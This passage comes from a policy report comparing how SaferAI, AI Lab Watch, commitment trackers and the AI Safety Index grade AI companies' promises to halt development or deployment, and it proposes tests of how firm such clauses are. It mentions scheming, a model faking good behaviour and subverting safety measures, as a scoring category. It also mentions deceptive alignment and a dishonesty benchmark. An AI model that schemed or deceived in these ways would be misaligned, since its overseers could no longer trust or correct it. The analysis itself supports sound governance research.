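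Meta gets the most favorable comments of the three. SaferAI finds both a clear commitment to put development on hold and a clear process for deciding when to do so. If Meta finds that nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, it commits not to develop the model further until it has identified adequate mitigations.

SaferAI would like more detail on how Meta would stop the work and secure the model during the pause. Meta promises that security only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". SaferAI also notes that Meta's halt covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which makes it a relative-risk clause.

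Meta has no process for withdrawing a model, and the authors suggest that this reflects its open release of weights, which Meta cannot take back once people have downloaded them. That explanation is reasonable, but being unable to recall the weights also makes the decision to release them more important. Anthropic, by contrast, can correct a mistaken release by switching the model off. Criterion 2.2.4 doesn't require companies that publish their weights to compensate with a stricter rule before release.

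These differences also affect the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching the best mark on every criterion. For halting, it is only 50%. But a company could probably score higher by combining clauses from different policies, such as Meta's step-by-step process, Anthropic's checks on models still in training, and Anthropic's commitment to withdraw a model it cannot make safe.

### Which marks are current?

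The revised study contains two different sets of scores for halting. OpenAI and Meta each have 50% in the main text and the detailed reasoning, but the full results table in the appendix has OpenAI at 25% and Meta at 75%.

The scores for the whole dimension show which set is current. Apart from halting, OpenAI has 16% for setting a risk tolerance, 33% for its risk indicators, 32% for its control indicators and 25% for showing that the two match. With the study's weights, its score for risk analysis and evaluation is:

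0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × (0.30 × 33 + 0.30 × 32 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.20 × *h*)

Here *h* is the mark for halting. The result is 25% if *h* is 25 and 28% if *h* is 50. For Meta, the same calculation gives 27% if *h* is 50 and 30% if *h* is 75.

| Company | Halting mark | Resulting score for the dimension | Where that score appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | Appendix table |
| OpenAI | 50% | 28% | Main results |
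| Meta | 75% | 30% | Appendix table |
| Meta | 50% | 27% | Main results |

The main results fit the 50% marks, so SaferAI evidently changed both marks, recalculated the scores and forgot to update the appendix table. Two other passages still reflect the old marks. One sentence in the main text gives Meta the top score in the dimension, at 30%, although the table beside it has OpenAI first with 28%. The appendix also describes Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt and a clear process.

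Anyone quoting the study should therefore use 50% for both Meta and OpenAI. The correction changes each company's overall score by only 0.8 of a point, but it puts them level on halting. Under the old marks, Meta had by far the best halt commitment and OpenAI's was no better than Amazon's.

(The overall peer ceiling has the same problem. It is 54% in the abstract, 51% in the main results and 52% in the appendix table.)

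### Earlier marks

SaferAI had already marked five of the companies on this criterion by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published the results. Google DeepMind and xAI had 10% each. The marks for the other three companies have since developed as follows:

| Company | July 2025 | Appendix table (not updated) | Main text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 50% |
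| Meta | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Meta's rating on SaferAI's scale fell from "excellent" to "important gaps", while OpenAI's score doubled. Neither change seems to come from a new policy. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their policies during the analysis, and the criterion's title is identical in July 2025 and March 2026. Most likely, the reviewers reread the same clauses and changed their minds. They may have begun to give more weight to withdrawing released models, which would have lowered Meta's score but would not explain OpenAI's rise.

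SaferAI acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgment and that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. Its scores for Meta suggest that the uncertainty is larger than that, because it has given what appears to be the same text marks 40 points apart on the same criterion. A 25-point difference between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one has the stronger halt commitment, unless the written reasons support it.

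Some neighbouring criteria did change. Companies had to define capability thresholds for "most" risks in July 2025, and for "all" risks by the time of the study. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for describing their thresholds in words both fell from 90% to 50%. Their scores for risk analysis and evaluation also fell, Anthropic's from 26% to 21% and OpenAI's from 34% to 28%. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can track progress, but these falls probably reflect stricter marking more than weaker policies.

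Comparisons with SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, are even less reliable, because those ratings covered everything a company had published, including research papers and the system cards for new models, while the later ones cover only the safety policy. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the two rounds as the same analysis. It reports that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's overall score in the first round and that Meta had overtaken it by July 2025.

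Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the scope. A policy is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Counting every document could favour large companies that publish a lot. System cards also vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to compare consistently.

The narrower scope probably helped Meta overtake Google DeepMind, which could no longer earn marks for its research. In the meantime, Meta had also published a safety policy, in February 2025. The change in their ranking is therefore very weak evidence about whether either company had become more willing to halt.

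SaferAI updated its public ratings again in July 2026, so the marks in the study are no longer its latest. Anthropic's 50% does not reflect its current policy. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 of the policy, which came out too late for them to score, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

### What SaferAI does not measure

Google DeepMind complained in July 2025 that SaferAI's ratings did not account for all of the company's safety work, Semafor reported. SaferAI accepts that a company with careful internal procedures but a thin policy may score below one that writes a good policy and does little. But it says it chose practices that companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

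This reply works well for halting, because outsiders cannot hold a company to an unpublished intention to stop when its safeguards fail. The opposite error is more worrying. A company can earn a high mark for a halt clause that it would ignore under commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues cannot detect this from documents, and say that outsiders would need independent audits to do so.

The criteria also assess whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set its capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It could then get full marks on criterion 2.2.4 without having to halt, as long as it promised to stop training at that threshold, explained how it would pause beforehand and described how it would withdraw a released model.

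SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, one of the twelve companies it scored, and discloses this conflict of interest several times. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It received some of the highest marks in the study, including 90% for a management risk committee and 90% for describing the level of security its models need.

A company that drafts its policy with SaferAI's help will naturally cover the subjects SaferAI considers important, which are also its scoring criteria, so favouritism is not the only possible explanation. The connection did not obviously help G42 on halting, where it scored 25%, the same as Amazon.

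## What do AI Lab Watch, commitment trackers and the AI Safety Index record about halting?

SaferAI has a criterion for halting, but it has little weight in its ratings. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) have no such criterion, and The Midas Project graded companies on the Seoul agreement as a whole. A company can therefore do well or badly in any of these comparisons for reasons unrelated to its halt commitment. They discuss halting mostly in their written comments.

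### Scoring what companies do

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch around a list of actions that AI companies could take to avert an existential catastrophe. He scored each company on public information about whether it was taking them. He grouped his criteria into seven categories and weighted them by their current importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. On 13 July 2025 the four highest-ranked companies had these scores:

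| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
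| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% |

A scheming model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. xAI and Microsoft scored 3% overall and DeepSeek 1%. Stein-Perlman said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls.

None of AI Lab Watch's categories is about halting. It would fit best under planning, which covers how a company prepares for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety is hard. OpenAI and Meta both scored 0% on planning, although both had already published policies that promised to halt development at a critical threshold. Stein-Perlman evidently gave them no credit for those clauses in that category.

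Meta's halt commitment also cannot have earned much in any other AI Lab Watch category. With the published weights, Meta's total is about 4.6%, of which 3.9 points are for boosting safety research and about 0.7 of a point is for all other categories combined. The commitment must therefore have added less than one percentage point, whereas SaferAI gave it 50%, the joint highest mark for halting in its study.

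Stein-Perlman mostly rewarded companies for building the safeguards whose absence is supposed to trigger a halt. In his security category, he scored companies on whether they were preparing to protect their models from even the best-resourced hackers in the world by the time AI greatly speeds up research. No company scored above 5%. If he was right, a company that had promised to stop training until it met such a standard would probably have to stop when its models could greatly speed up research.

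That is useful to know alongside a company's halt commitment, because a company gives up little by making a firm promise if its safeguards will be ready in time. But companies set their own security standards, which may be lower than his. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, requires protection against most attackers, so Anthropic could meet its own condition for continuing and still score 3%.

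The version of the scorecard that Stein-Perlman launched in 2024 came closer to covering halting. One deployment criterion gave credit to companies that either kept their most powerful models private, for instance by selling access over the internet, or named a specific risk-assessment result that would make them stop releasing model weights. The second option is a deployment halt. But a company that never published its weights met the criterion without promising to withhold anything, so the criterion tested for a halt commitment only among developers that do publish them, such as Meta. Another criterion gave credit for committing to assess risks before deployment, which does not commit a company to stop if it finds danger.

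By July 2025 the scorecard no longer had a deployment category. In the final version, Anthropic scored 14% for preventing misuse and OpenAI scored 9%, slightly higher than in July. Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025, and that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. His scores therefore predate the policies that companies rewrote in 2026.

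### The commitments page

Stein-Perlman kept his list of company commitments separate from the scores, but his remarks announcing the list are more relevant to halting than the scorecard is. He argued on AI Lab Watch that companies can make good commitments even when people disagree about the risks, because a commitment can depend on warning signs, as in the if-then structure of a safety policy. He also wanted companies to distinguish between explaining what they plan to do in a situation and committing to do it. By that test, Magic's statement that its safety measures "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case" reads more like a plan.

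He then considered steps that would hurt a company acting alone and achieve little unless the others followed. He suggested that a company commit to taking such steps if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and that it explain how it could get that assurance. A pause in training is an obvious candidate for this kind of commitment.

Under Stein-Perlman's proposal, a company has no duty to stop until its rivals have agreed to stop as well. Under Karnofsky's escape clause, the company has that duty from the start and is released only if a careless rival gets too close.

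In 2026 the leading developers moved towards the second kind of promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them wanted other well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The institute objects that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The proposals also seem to fall short of Stein-Perlman's condition, since a company can hardly explain how it would get assurance about a pause whose terms nobody has set.

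### Can a company keep the Seoul promise without a halt clause?

In its Seoul Commitment Tracker of February 2025, The Midas Project gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade for the quality of its written policy and, where there was evidence, for how the company had carried it out. The group also judged whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the agreement.

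Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not, according to the announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited several policies with addressing serious risks, such as biological weapons and deceptive alignment.

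An F probably meant that there was no policy to grade. Of the eight signatories without a frontier safety policy in METR's index, six were among the original sixteen, and there were also six Fs.

The announcement doesn't explain how the group treated halting, but its figures imply that at least one company it counted as fulfilling every component had a policy that, on METR's reading, lacked a deployment halt, a development halt or both. If ten of the sixteen companies fell short, six fulfilled every component. In March 2025, METR also listed exactly six companies, all original signatories, for halting both deployment and development. One of them was Meta, which The Midas Project counted as falling short, so at most five of the six companies that The Midas Project passed were on METR's list.

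The inference depends on comparing two organisations' readings made about a month apart. The Midas Project may have read a clause more generously than METR did, and Amazon's firm promise not to deploy would be easy to accept. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that a company could count as having kept the whole agreement without promising both halts, even though the agreement requires both. Meta's case suggests that promising both was not enough either, since Meta had done so and failed on some component.

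The simpler test is whether a company has published a policy at all, and a policy counts with or without a halt clause. METR's index includes Cohere's policy among its twelve, although METR's catalogue lists no halt condition for it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) applies the same test. It describes the promise not to develop or deploy as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But the signatories it counts as failing to honour their commitment are the eight that published no policy, including all three Chinese signatories. By that measure, twelve of the twenty companies kept their word, though METR's catalogue lists both kinds of halt for only six of them.

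*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. This method suits promises to do something regularly, such as publishing reports, because outsiders can check whether the reports exist.

Scoring conduct works less well for halting. Suppose the invented chatbot company promises to hold back any model whose filter fails, then releases ten models on schedule. Unless it publishes its test results, outsiders can't tell whether every filter passed or the company ignored a failure. Until a company reaches its own threshold without adequate safeguards, there is no conduct to score, so a tracker can assess only the wording of the commitment.

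### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets, with a column for each company, and sent them to seven outside experts. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode.

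Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged these grades into a score for each domain, averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, and kept the individual grades confidential. One reviewer could therefore lower a company's grade sharply for a weak halting clause while another ignored the clause, and readers would see only the average.

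| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

(The institute gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one passage and a C in its table. The C, which Axios also reported, is consistent with the other grades. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, and the institute evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66.)

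In the AI Safety Index, halt commitments belong mainly under safety frameworks, the domain for published policies. For the risk assessment domain, the Future of Life Institute tells reviewers to look at assessments that companies have carried out, not at stated commitments. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of the overall score, so a full letter grade there changes it by only 0.17 points. If the panel had given Anthropic's policy a C- instead of a B-, the company's overall score would have been about 2.49, still a C+ and the highest. An F would have lowered it to about 2.21, just below OpenAI's.

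### Where halting appears in the evidence

None of the 37 indicators records whether a company has promised to halt. The closest indicator, in the information-sharing domain, records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could endorse this ban for everyone without having a halt clause in its own policy.

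The safety frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index has four indicators, which match SaferAI's four dimensions. In explaining why risk analysis matters, the Future of Life Institute argues that companies cannot decide consistently when to halt development or add safeguards without measurable limits.

In July 2025, the institute gave reviewers SaferAI's scores, including one for halting (criterion 2.2.4). The next edition instead summarised the policies in prose, alongside the EU Code of Practice. The 2026 sheets keep that format and add the relevant laws of California, New York and Illinois. Halting no longer has its own row, because a single row on putting a company's risk tolerance into practice covers everything that SaferAI divides among several criteria.

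The remaining material on halting is scattered across the sheets. OpenAI's halt at the critical level is the last item in a list of required safeguards. Under decision-making, the sheets mention xAI's power to shut systems down temporarily and quote its view that the benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. The institute infers that a bad test result may not automatically lead xAI to pause development or stop deployment. A reviewer would have to read several rows to piece together each company's position.

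The sheets also leave out at least one commitment. The institute quotes the Seoul agreement's halt commitment under Mistral, which has no policy of its own. Z.ai signed the same agreement, but its column on safety frameworks refers only to a set of Chinese industry commitments, and none of the passages quoted from them covers halting. The institute's reviewers may have considered Z.ai's signature under information sharing, which has a separate indicator for the Seoul agreement.

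This omission probably made little difference to the grades, because the institute labels such commitments as reference material for companies that have published no policy. Mistral received an F even though its column included the Seoul text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautioned that Chinese companies received low grades partly because it scores norms of self-governance, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on their own policies. This would be a good reason to omit a halt clause if the state could be expected to order the halt instead.

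The 2026 sheets give only limited support for it. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rules on how companies identify or treat these risks. Shanghai and Shenzhen require advance assessment or compliance review of high-risk AI, but those rules don't directly apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The voluntary standards cover risk management more generally. A Chinese regulator could presumably intervene, but the sheets list no rule that would require it to.

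The index's one clear advantage over the other comparisons is its more recent evidence. The panel judged version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and a new policy from Meta, all dated April 2026. METR's catalogue and SaferAI's published study both used Anthropic's version 2.2. The B- and SaferAI's 50% for halting therefore apply to different versions of Anthropic's policy, and the version that received the B- no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally.

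### Who can order a halt?

The reviewers had more to say about authority than about the wording of halt clauses. A promise to stop has little force if nobody inside the company has the power to enforce it against the people who want to release the model. The Future of Life Institute sets out who makes that decision at the five companies with policies:

| Company | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
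|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The CEO, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve some decisions |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A board committee may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | The policy names no board committee |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board has oversight, but the policy doesn't specify its power over deployment |
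| xAI | The policy names nobody | The policy names nobody |

At Anthropic, the board and trust must approve a decision to proceed if it depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose most of the risk anyway. In other cases, the CEO and the officer share their decision with the board and trust, and the institute finds it unclear whether either body could veto it.

OpenAI's board committee has the broadest stated power, because it can require a different course of action whatever the reason for the original decision. The reviewers nevertheless focused on the earlier stage, and the institute recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. METR quotes this same arrangement, which the index treats as a weakness, as OpenAI's condition for halting deployment.

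The complaint about Google DeepMind is more basic, because the institute couldn't identify any internal body that can halt deployment independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind says it will release a model externally only after the right people find the remaining risk acceptable, and for its most dangerous capability levels this includes a written safety case. But if outsiders don't know who those people are, they can't tell whether any of them had a reason to say no.

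xAI's case is the simplest, because no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. One reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". SaferAI gave xAI 50% for halting, the same mark as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, largely on the strength of its statement that it may shut a system down. On this company the index is probably the better guide, since a power to stop that nobody in particular holds, and that no test result obliges anyone to use, is very close to having no commitment.

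### The panel's view of weakened pauses

The AI Safety Index's best-known finding about halting is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. This is one of the index's key findings but isn't in the grades, and the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests.

In its detailed discussion, the Future of Life Institute attributes the criticism of Anthropic to one reviewer, who judged that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism is that Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. The institute also cites one reviewer for the claims that OpenAI and Meta had rolled back their commitments and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier ones. It adds that reviewers saw the same problem at all the developers,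 since none has to apply its policy strictly if competitors don't follow similar practices.

The claims may well be correct, and the one about Anthropic fits what Stelling and colleagues say about version 3 of its policy. But the finding is best read as a few experts' opinion of the texts, not as something that seven people scored separately. It also combines changes from different periods. The OpenAI policy dates from April 2025, and SaferAI later gave it 50% for halting. Anthropic made its change in February 2026.

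The overall grades did not follow the criticism. Anthropic kept its C+ from the winter 2025 edition to the summer 2026 edition, although it gave up its unilateral commitment in between. Google DeepMind stayed at C, and Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it had the same policy at the time of both editions, so a new retreat on pausing can't explain the drop.

Each reviewer gives a single grade for a whole domain, and halting is only a small part of that grade. Reviewers praised Anthropic's policy for its detailed definitions and plans for outside review, and credited Meta with stronger threat modelling (analysis of how a catastrophe could happen). A company that improves in all these areas may get a higher grade even if it weakens its promise to stop.

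## What separates a firm halt commitment from a conditional one?

METR, SaferAI and the reviewers for the AI Safety Index look at different features of a halt clause. Their criteria and complaints imply seven tests of firmness: which verb the clause uses, whether outsiders can see the trigger, which activity stops, what allows it to resume, who decides, whether competitors' behaviour matters, and how easily the company can amend the clause. Failing one test can make a commitment conditional even if the rest of the clause is strict.

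### The seven tests

A company that says it "may" act cannot break that commitment, because doing nothing is also consistent with it. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary wording in most companies' pause commitments, and they show how changing only the verbs can weaken a policy. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. "Should" is harder to classify, as Naver's policy shows.

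A policy can say what a company "will" do without committing it to halt. In version 3.0 of its policy, Google DeepMind lists conditions under which a model "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development or deployment. The list covers when the company may go ahead but not when it must stop, and the words "for example" leave room for other grounds for doing so. METR quotes this passage as a condition for halting both development and deployment. SaferAI gives Google DeepMind 10% for halting because it finds no clear commitment to put development on hold. That score is fair on development but harsh on deployment, because Google DeepMind does require internal approval before releasing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds.

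A trigger is visible to outsiders if they can check it without relying on the company's judgement. SaferAI wants thresholds that match the tests a company runs, preferably with numbers, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues say no company sets a measurable threshold of this kind, but METR quotes two figures from xAI that come close. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These triggers are unusually clear, but a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would meet the MASK threshold. The biology and chemistry test is also internal, so outsiders have to trust xAI for the result.

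METR's separate lists for development and deployment show which activity stops, but not always for which models. G42 promises to pause capability work on "the model", which, read literally, would let it pause one model and train its successor. Anthropic's version 2.2 avoids this problem by covering every model in training that is at least as capable as the one that needs better security. Google DeepMind limits its clause by activity, stating that the goals for its anti-misuse safeguards are "required only for external deployment, not further development".

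The title of SaferAI's halting criterion includes a restart condition, which requires the pause to last "until sufficient controls are implemented". Such a condition can determine how long a halt lasts. Suppose the invented chatbot company stops because hired attackers got around its filter in two days. If it can resume once it has written a plan for a better filter, the halt may last a week, but if the new filter must first withstand attackers for a month, the halt will last at least that long and perhaps much longer.

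A halt is more likely when a board can only block a release, and less likely when a chief executive can overrule a recommendation to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that final authority usually rests with executives.

A company can also avoid a firm halt clause by rewriting it before it applies. METR lists all twelve companies as planning to update their policies, which makes sense while tests and safeguards are improving. But a company has the strongest reason to revise a halt clause when the clause is about to restrict it. According to SaferAI, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required the standard.

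A halt commitment is harder to weaken when the company needs someone else's approval to change it. Magic needs its board's consent, with input from outside security and safety advisers, to change the benchmarks that serve as its trigger. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing down.

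### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft and G42 have clauses that read as firm. Microsoft says that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment". G42 says that if it cannot achieve a necessary security level, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

| Test | Microsoft | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Will pause" | "Must" |
| Trigger | A risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | A required security or deployment level it cannot achieve |
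| What stops | Development and deployment | Capability work if security falls short; deployment is "restricted" if anti-misuse safeguards fall short |
| What allows work to resume | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" | Not stated, but presumably reaching the required level |
| Who decides | Designated senior executives manage the risks | A governance board of senior staff oversees the policy |
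| Competitors | The clause does not mention them | The clause does not mention them |
| Amendment | Reviews every six months | Must add a stricter threshold once a model reaches the current one |

SaferAI gives each company 25% for halting. In its summary of Microsoft's weaknesses, SaferAI calls the threshold for a pause vague. The sentence that sets the threshold is vague, since Microsoft does not define "sufficiently" there.

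The rest of Microsoft's policy largely fills the gap. In a passage METR quotes under deployment safeguards, Microsoft says it applies safeguards so that a model's risk level "remains at medium". It rates a model as high risk if, for example, the model gives someone with a scientific education meaningful help in making and using a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Together, these passages imply that Microsoft must pause if a model still rates high after it has applied its safeguards. Microsoft also commits to publishing information on each model's risk classification, while taking care with hazardous details, so outsiders might see the rating that triggers a pause. Microsoft still decides what counts as "meaningful", but nearly every other company with a similar threshold also makes that judgment for itself.

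The restart condition is a bigger weakness. Mitigation "practices" could evolve because a researcher publishes a better technique, even if Microsoft has not yet applied it to the paused model. A stricter clause would require Microsoft to install the new safeguards and test the model again before restarting.

SaferAI's mark for Microsoft looks too low, especially compared with the 50% it gives xAI for an optional shutdown. Microsoft's commitment is worded more firmly and covers both activities.

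SaferAI makes three criticisms of G42's clause:

- G42 should pause development if any required safeguard falls short, not only security.
- It should describe a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable.
- It should say when and how it would withdraw a released model.

The demand to pause development for any failed safeguard is the least convincing. G42 monitors for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are mainly risks of misuse. If its filter is weak but its storage is secure, keeping the model off the market addresses most of the danger, and G42 already promises to restrict deployment in this case. The demand would be more convincing for a company that expects its models to act against its wishes, because such a model could do harm before release.

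SaferAI is right that G42 doesn't describe a process for pausing. G42 does require its safeguards to be in place before a model reaches the capability threshold, which should give some warning, but it doesn't say who would stop a training run or when.

The criticism about withdrawal is partly right. G42 says it will monitor released models to see whether they have reached a threshold and need stronger safeguards. If one does and G42 cannot provide them, "the model's deployment must be restricted", and that wording does not exempt a model already on sale. But G42 gives no procedure or deadline for restricting it.

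The weakest part of G42's clause is the word "restricted", though SaferAI does not object to it. G42 could limit a dangerous model to a few hundred business customers and say that it had restricted deployment. G42's promise to stop development is firm, but its promise on deployment is conditional because "restricted" is undefined. Microsoft's clause is firm if "sufficiently" means reaching medium risk, and conditional if Microsoft can choose another meaning later.

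G42 also uses other companies' models in its tests, but its threshold stays the same however careless those companies become. If a G42 model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The outside model is only evidence of what G42's model can do.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Under a relative-risk clause, a company judges its model's risk against what competitors or existing tools already make possible. Companies place these clauses at different points in the if-then structure of a halt commitment, which affects how much of the commitment the clauses can undo.

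Meta's halt commitment depends partly on what other models can already do. Its critical threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios in its policy. Suppose a rival has released a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and Meta then trains a model with the same ability. Because that ability is no longer unique, Meta's model may never reach the critical threshold. Meta would then have no duty to stop development, even though an equally dangerous model would have required a halt before the rival's release.

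Google DeepMind makes the comparison later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It may also judge its own security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of comparable models. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 did not allow the company to justify deployment this way.

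Stelling and colleagues also say that Google DeepMind measures its capability thresholds against "widely available" models. That seems to confuse the two steps of judging whether a model is dangerous and deciding how well the company must protect it. In a footnote they quote elsewhere, Google DeepMind says its misuse thresholds compare a model with "a baseline without generative AI". A rival's release therefore affects only the second step.

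Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer has reached or is about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

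Anthropic's promise to pause training is firm on its own, but if Anthropic can lower the security standard when a competitor is careless, the policy as a whole is conditional. SaferAI's 50% score for halting doesn't reflect this, because SaferAI discusses the competitor clause under a neighbouring criterion, on whether the safeguards keep risk at an acceptable level.

Comparison is not a problem in itself. To decide whether a model is dangerous, a company has to ask what people could already do without it, or it would have to halt over information in any library. The baseline matters more. In a passage METR quotes, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Like Google DeepMind's world without generative AI, that baseline stays the same when a competitor releases a new model. Meta's baseline moves. (OpenAI also has a separate clause that takes competitors'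 practices into account when it judges its safeguards, so its fixed baseline does not settle the whole decision.)

The main objection to a moving baseline is that companies' standards could fall together. Stelling and colleagues attribute this concern to several researchers, including Alaga and Chen in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025). Suppose three companies each have a filter that withstands attackers for thirty days, and each may match the weakest filter on a comparable model. One company rushes out a model whose filter lasts ten days, so the other two can now release at ten days as well. If one of them later slips to three days, that becomes the new standard. At each step, the other companies can follow the first one down without breaking a promise, and if the first had made no promise, no company has broken one.

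A company that copies a rival's weaker standard gives attackers a second weak filter to try. It would also be adding a great deal of risk if the rival then repaired its own filter or a government ordered the rival to withdraw its model, either of which might happen. Each decision to follow can still look reasonable on its own, because an attacker could use the rival's weaker model anyway.

Google DeepMind's willingness to match competitors' security is even harder to justify than its similar rule for deployment. Once a weakly protected model is public, anyone can use it, so releasing another may add little risk. But a competitor's poorly guarded weights may not have been stolen yet, and a second company with equally poor security gives thieves another target.

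According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum notes in its June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A careful company might stop and lose customers and researchers to a careless one, and the same dangerous capability might still reach the public.

This cost is real, and it led Karnofsky to suggest an escape clause. It explains why a company would want flexibility, but it does not show that the public is safer when every company has it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies may need some way to coordinate.

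Anthropic's conditional clause is probably the least harmful of the three. It requires the company to admit publicly that it has lowered its standard and to argue for rules that would bind its competitors too. Meta's and Google DeepMind's clauses require neither. Meta's use of its clause would be the hardest to detect, because the company has nothing to announce if it never classifies a model as critical.

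### What a grader would ask beyond the wording

A clause could pass all seven tests and still fail in practice. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose a way to grade whole policies that takes this into account. They set out seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and suggest grading policies on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

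None of the criteria is specifically about halting. But the authors describe "red lines" at which a developer must pause and reassess how to make a system safe, and a grader could apply each criterion to such a promise:

| Criterion | Indicators | Question about a halt commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3 | Is there evidence that stopping at this point would prevent the harm? |
| Robustness | 4 | Would the company stop in time if its tests underestimated the model? |
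| Feasibility | 3 | Can it build the required safeguards, and can it afford to wait for them? |
| Compliance | 4 | Do staff have a reason to report a failed test, and does anyone check? |
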